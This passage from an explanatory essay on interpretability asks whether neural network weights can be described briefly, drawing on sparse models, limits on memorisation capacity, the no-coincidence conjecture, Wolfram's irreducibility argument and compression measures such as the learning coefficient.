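|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training therefore makes single weights much easier to explain, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still have no reliable rule for when they matter. Even where there is such a rule, it doesn't explain what the weight does. The test also favours sparse models, since single weights may be the wrong units for dense ones.

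### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They designed the training so that a computation could start in either model, switch to the other partway through, and still produce good predictions.

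They then edited one node in the sparse model to indicate that a string had opened with a single quotation mark when it had opened with a double one, and used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So the dense model represents these properties in a form that can be changed through the bridges. But the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one's activations and predictions, so this isn't independent evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

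### What the price pays for

If a tidy network needs far more resources than a messy one with the same performance, the mess was probably useful. The tidy skull network didn't need to be larger. The original bred network was so compact that training its architecture by gradient descent couldn't reproduce the skull until Kumar and colleagues had converted it to the larger layered form. However, breeding the tidy network took a long search guided by people.

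Gao and colleagues estimate that training a sparse language model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense one with the same capability. Much of this gap comes from current hardware and training methods, rather than from any usefulness of the mess. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered ones. Many neurons in the sparse models also stopped working during training, which better methods might prevent.

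The number of weights is a better guide. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so the tradeoff seems to ease with scale. But a wider model also takes more bits to describe, because the description has to specify which weights are nonzero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, this adds about 11 bits per nonzero weight to the 16 bits for its value. The sparse model is the shorter description only if a dense model with the same loss needs at least 1.7 times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero ones.

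Part of what the models learn also stays outside the sparse weights. The researchers added a dense table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, about 4.2 million, that stores which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise this. Longer training improved the models' predictions but didn't make the models tidier, since their circuits generally grew larger.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested a different kind of tidiness. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and limited how many MLP neurons could be active at once, without forcing any weights to zero. Models limited to 8 active neurons needed layers about 2.3 times as wide as those limited to 64 to reach the same loss.

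Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, with at most 8 active for each token. It performs about as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. When a language model wrote descriptions of the main model's neurons, those descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons stay polysemantic under this kind of limit on activity, but the simple stories used to train this model may contain fewer concepts for each neuron to combine.

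Each MLP layer of the sparse model has 4.2 million weights, eight times as many as the dense model's, but only about 4,000 of them carry the inputs and outputs of the neurons active on a given token. As with parameter components, the description of the whole network is much longer than the description for one token. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse neurons. In these models, then, the mixing is useful because it lets a much narrower layer perform similarly.

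Nobody knows whether the same holds for large models. Gao and colleagues found that on harder tasks, their sparse models still spread some concepts over several nodes. They suggest that a little superposition may always be worth having, or that models with millions of neurons per layer would no longer need it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping larger weight-sparse models interpretable was still difficult in late 2026, so researchers have not yet tested which is right.

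## Random weights and memorised facts: where no short description is expected

No training method can shorten a list of a million unrelated birthdays. A network that has learned the list must hold all that information in its weights, however tidy they are. Stored facts are therefore the strongest case for the view that the messiness is irreducible. Networks with random weights also support this view, because training has not yet given them any order.

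### Two bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can hold by training GPT-2-style models on biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Since the researchers drew the values at random, they knew how much information the biographies contained. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes log₂(67,200) = 16.0 bits. The birth city (one of 200) takes 7.6 bits, the university (300) 8.2, the major (100) 6.6 and the employer (263) 8.0, which makes about 47 bits per person. The city of work adds almost nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters, so one table of 263 entries covers everybody.

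Nobody can shorten the other 47 bits. There are about 2⁴⁷ equally likely combinations, and a code that uses fewer bits for some of them has to use more for others. Describing a million people therefore takes 47 million bits, not counting their names.

After 1,000 exposures to each fact in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size and shape. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

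Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on data with no pattern. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised a string predicts its tokens well, so someone with access to the model could store the string in fewer bits. The total number of bits saved measures how much the model remembers. This total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, even when the researchers added more strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

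The exact figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the test with another family of transformers and reports 0.78 bits. All these figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, since gradient descent may not find the best way to use them.

They do, however, put a floor under the length of any description, which no failed search can do. Suppose someone had a description of one of Morris and colleagues' full models that gave the same predictions but took only 1 bit per parameter. They could use it to save 3.6 bits per parameter on the random strings, so the description and the shortened strings together would take less space than the strings alone. For random data that is almost always impossible. A full model stored at 16 bits per weight can therefore shrink by a factor of four or five at most, whatever units an analyst chooses. For the biographies,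 the limit is about eight. (This ignores the option of regenerating the data from a random seed.)

The irreducible view is close to correct for such networks, but their contents are easy to describe. A plain list of the people would take up about an eighth as much space as the 16-bit weights, and anyone could read it. The list doesn't explain how the network finds an entry, but that explanation may be short.

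### How full is a language model?

Ordinary text has patterns, so a language model doesn't have to store it item by item. Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text word for word. When they trained small models on real text, the models memorised it until they reached capacity. Predictions on new text started to improve only when the training data exceeded that capacity, probably because the models then had to save space by using patterns that many texts share.

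Nobody has measured how many bits of a large language model store facts and how many are shared machinery. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides indirect evidence from 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models answered no more of these questions correctly than older models of the same size. On general benchmarks, by contrast, earlier research had found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months.

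This suggests that skills can be compressed much further than researchers once managed, while obscure facts cannot. But Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes knowledge look more closely tied to size than it is. This problem affects the comparison over time less.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's memorised content from content shared across many texts. They measured how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. A direction involved in many texts has a large effect on this average, while one involved in only a single memorised passage strongly affects the loss on that passage but barely changes the average. They removed the directions with the least average effect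 from three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B.

| Ability | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Recalling facts | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3 to 16% |

The edit raised the loss on general text by about 0.18 nats, so it also removed some things that are more widely useful. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on who runs which company but barely changed on some of the most common types of fact.

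The same edit worked even better on an image classifier that the researchers had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The classifier had memorised 82% of the wrong labels, and the edit reduced this to 3.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%. The memorised labels were a real part of the weights, and removing most of them improved the network, as the training view would predict.

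In the language model, though, a direction that few texts use doesn't necessarily hold an incompressible fact. When Merullo and colleagues removed such directions, arithmetic suffered more than recall of facts. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Feucht and colleagues found a compact mechanism for addition in Llama, so some of what Merullo and colleagues removed may also be compact mechanisms that are rarely needed. The percentages they report therefore don't show how much of the model is a lookup table.

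A model may also memorise a lot of useless information. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, at 100 exposures per fact, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful texts with a special token, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

### Should every coincidence have an explanation?

Before training, each weight in a network is an independent random number, so the exact weights have no short description (again ignoring the seed). The network's behaviour can still have patterns, as when Heap and colleagues found readable SAE features in random transformers. The harder question is whether a network could do something remarkable for no reason anyone could identify.

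The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs.

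A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs (2²⁰) that end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about a thousand such cases. If the outputs were independent, the probability of finding none would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with no such case almost certainly has some special structure. For example, it might flip every bit, so that final zeros always become ones.

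The conjecture says that there is a single fast checking procedure for all circuits. Every circuit with the surprising property has an explanation, not too long, that makes the checker accept it. For 99% of random circuits, no explanation makes the checker accept. The conjecture allows for the other 1% because a circuit can have a structure that makes the property likely without guaranteeing it. With 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a much stronger claim that most complexity theorists doubt.

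The Alignment Research Center cares about this conjecture because a trained network also does something surprising when it predicts its training data far better than a random network would. If the conjecture is false, the Center says it might stop believing that such behaviour can always be explained.

Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may not be useful to a human reader, and the Center doesn't require them to be. They may also be long, since "not too long" means polynomial in the size of the circuit, which would allow a trillion-symbol explanation for a circuit with a million gates. The Center suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit would be enough, but an explanation as long as the circuit is compatible with the irreducible view. The conjecture is only about whether the structure exists and can be checked, so the explanation doesn't have to be shorter than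 the circuit.

### Random networks as a test bed

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, want to move the question from circuits to neural networks. This requires random networks that behave like random functions, so that a coincidence is surprising. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they prove that a random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

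The proof follows the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. If two inputs are uncorrelated, their correlation after one more layer is

(average of the activation function)² ÷ (average of its square).

For a ReLU, the average is 0.40 and the average square is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.32 after one layer. The correlation rises to 0.49 after two layers and 0.60 after three, and keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for almost every input. Subtracting 0.40 from the ReLU makes its average zero. Uncorrelated inputs then stay uncorrelated, and any correlation between other inputs fades with depth. Tanh, which is symmetric around zero, has the same effect.

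Dunbar and Aaronson then restate the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. This version seems to need a small correction. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so a random network has one such input on average. About 37% of random networks would then have none by chance, and a checker can't accept all of those while rejecting 99% of random networks. Considering only half of the outputs would make the property rare.

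The researchers who proposed this version of the conjecture take no position on whether it is true. If it is false, they think that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. The inference from circuits to AI models is uncertain, because a trained network gets its abilities from millions of small improvements, each of which had to help with the data. A network that had the same abilities by pure luck would be much harder to explain.

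### Predicting a network without running it

The Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd also run a practical test with random networks, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. According to the official page, contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer over normally distributed inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average. The challenge tests whether a program that analyses the weights can be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

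In the page's example, the network has 8 layers of 256 neurons and the budget is 34 billion arithmetic operations, enough to run the network about 32,000 times. The final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with any share below one half counted as one half.

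The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the networks are random because estimating the behaviour of trained networks this way is hard even for tiny ones. The Center wants to solve the random case first and then adapt the method after each step of training. Its own methods beat sampling for very wide networks but break down as networks get deeper.

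The wide networks show that some facts about a network's behaviour can be easy to obtain even when its weights are incompressible. An average over all inputs can be much simpler than the function it summarises. A winning program could therefore predict the averages well without predicting the output for any one input, so it wouldn't give a short description of the network.

One contestant's result also shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from a failed method. *Measuring the Ceiling of a Method Class* (trim_qewas, 2026) describes an attempt to calculate how means and correlations pass through the 32-layer networks of the first phase. Even if both had been exactly right at each step, the method's error would have been almost eight times that of the second-placed entry. The limit came from this family of methods, and other contestants had found better ones.

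### Whatever happens to work

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that trained networks mostly have no mechanism to find. In his view, training picks out a complicated computation that happens to give the right results, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern would be that those stones were available.

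The argument rests on computational irreducibility, Wolfram's term for the property of a process whose result can't be predicted without running every step. Wolfram studies it in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change colour by the same simple rule. Some rules produce patterns so intricate that finding the thousandth row seems to require computing every row before it.

To connect this to learning, Wolfram built grids in which each cell could follow one of two rules. A program changed one cell's rule at random, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. The program usually succeeded, and each run found a different solution. Most of the solutions looked like intricate patterns that just happened to last 50 steps. Similar grids learned to compute a simple mathematical function,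 again without any mechanism that Wolfram could identify.

The step from these grids to trained networks is weak in several places. First, a system can be computationally irreducible and still have a short description. If a two-colour cellular automaton sets each cell's next colour from the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours, its rule takes only 8 bits to write down, even if nobody can predict the thousandth row without computing the other 999. Conversely, a table of random birthdays has no short description, but looking up an entry is quick. Even if Wolfram is right that a network's computation has no shortcut, the network could still have a short description that someone can follow from input to output.

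A transformer also does a fixed number of steps for each token, so without a shortcut, an analyst of a 32-layer model only has to go through all 32 layers. The lack of a shortcut would matter more for long chains of reasoning, where each token depends on the ones before it.

Wolfram judged whether there was a mechanism mostly by looking at pictures of the computation. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network would have failed that test too, since its weights look jumbled until someone writes them as waves. Wolfram expects the processes in the grids to be computationally irreducible but doesn't prove it.

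The 50-step experiment even has a simple solution, which uses the second rule in just one well-chosen cell. Random changes rarely produce it, and the procedure doesn't favour it once another solution works. Wolfram takes this as a sign of how learning works in general. It fits the training view at least as well, because a simple solution exists and the search doesn't select for simplicity. Wolfram's procedure had no equivalent of the weight decay that pushed the modular addition network away from its memorised solution.

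Wolfram does allow for "pockets of computational reducibility" where simple laws hold, and leaves open whether they will cover anything we care about. The circles that language models use for addition look like one such pocket. Wolfram's argument is a good reason not to assume that every part of a network has a neat mechanism, but it gives no estimate of how many parts lack one.

### Measuring how far the weights can move

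Compression gives a more direct estimate of how much detail in the weights matters. The simplest method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models kept all their stored facts when 16-bit weights were reduced to 8 bits, so at least half of the bits in each weight were unnecessary for storing those facts. At 4 bits, capacity fell from 2 bits of facts per parameter to 0.7. Since 4 bits have room for 2 bits of facts, a better compression method might preserve more.

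*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates such results to the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the set of weights with an error below some limit shrinks as we lower the limit. Suppose a network has two weights and an error of x² + y², where x and y are the weights' distances from their best values. To make the error 100 times smaller, both weights have to be 10 times as precise, which takes 3.3 more bits each. If the second weight makes no difference, the error is just x², and the same improvement takes 3.3 more bits in total.

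In general, the number of bits needed to specify good enough weights grows roughly as

λ × log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the error allowed above the minimum. If every one of d weights matters independently, λ is d/2, which is 1 in the first example. In the second, λ is ½. Neural networks have many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, so their λ is usually well below d/2. Urdshals and colleagues prove that λ also sets the leading term in the overhead of a two-part description of a model and its data.

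They then tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. For each saved model, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. Over a large part of training, the number of levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Models with a larger λ also tended to be harder to compress by other methods.

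Both quantities grew during training, so the language models became more complicated, whereas the modular addition network's weights became simpler during cleanup. This difference makes sense if a language model keeps learning facts and special cases, though the measurements don't show what the extra complexity consists of. Any cleanup in Pythia was either too small to outweigh the growth or happened outside the range where the relationship held.

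These results have large uncertainties. The estimates of λ depend on the settings used to compute them, and Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between the estimates and the true values. A rise of 0.5 nats is also large, since it multiplies the model's average uncertainty about the next token by 1.65. The model could lose a lot of rare knowledge without exceeding that margin.

A large λ doesn't prove that a network is irreducible either, because λ doesn't measure patterns among the weights. A network could, for example, work only if its weights, read in order, matched successive digits of π. Every weight would matter, so λ would be at its maximum, but one formula would generate them all. A small λ does guarantee a shorter description, since an analyst can round the weights more coarsely.

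Pruning, which removes weights or sets them to zero, needs similar care. Urdshals and colleagues mention an earlier result in which adjusting 200 numbers was enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to a new task at 90% of full performance. Those numbers are a very short description of the change, but using them still requires the original model. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the two kinds of complexity are related.

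Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 4 makes a network's file four times smaller, but the network keeps the same neurons, attention heads and connections, so it is no easier to understand. If Nanda and colleagues had only rounded the weights of the modular addition network, they would not have learned that it adds by rotation.
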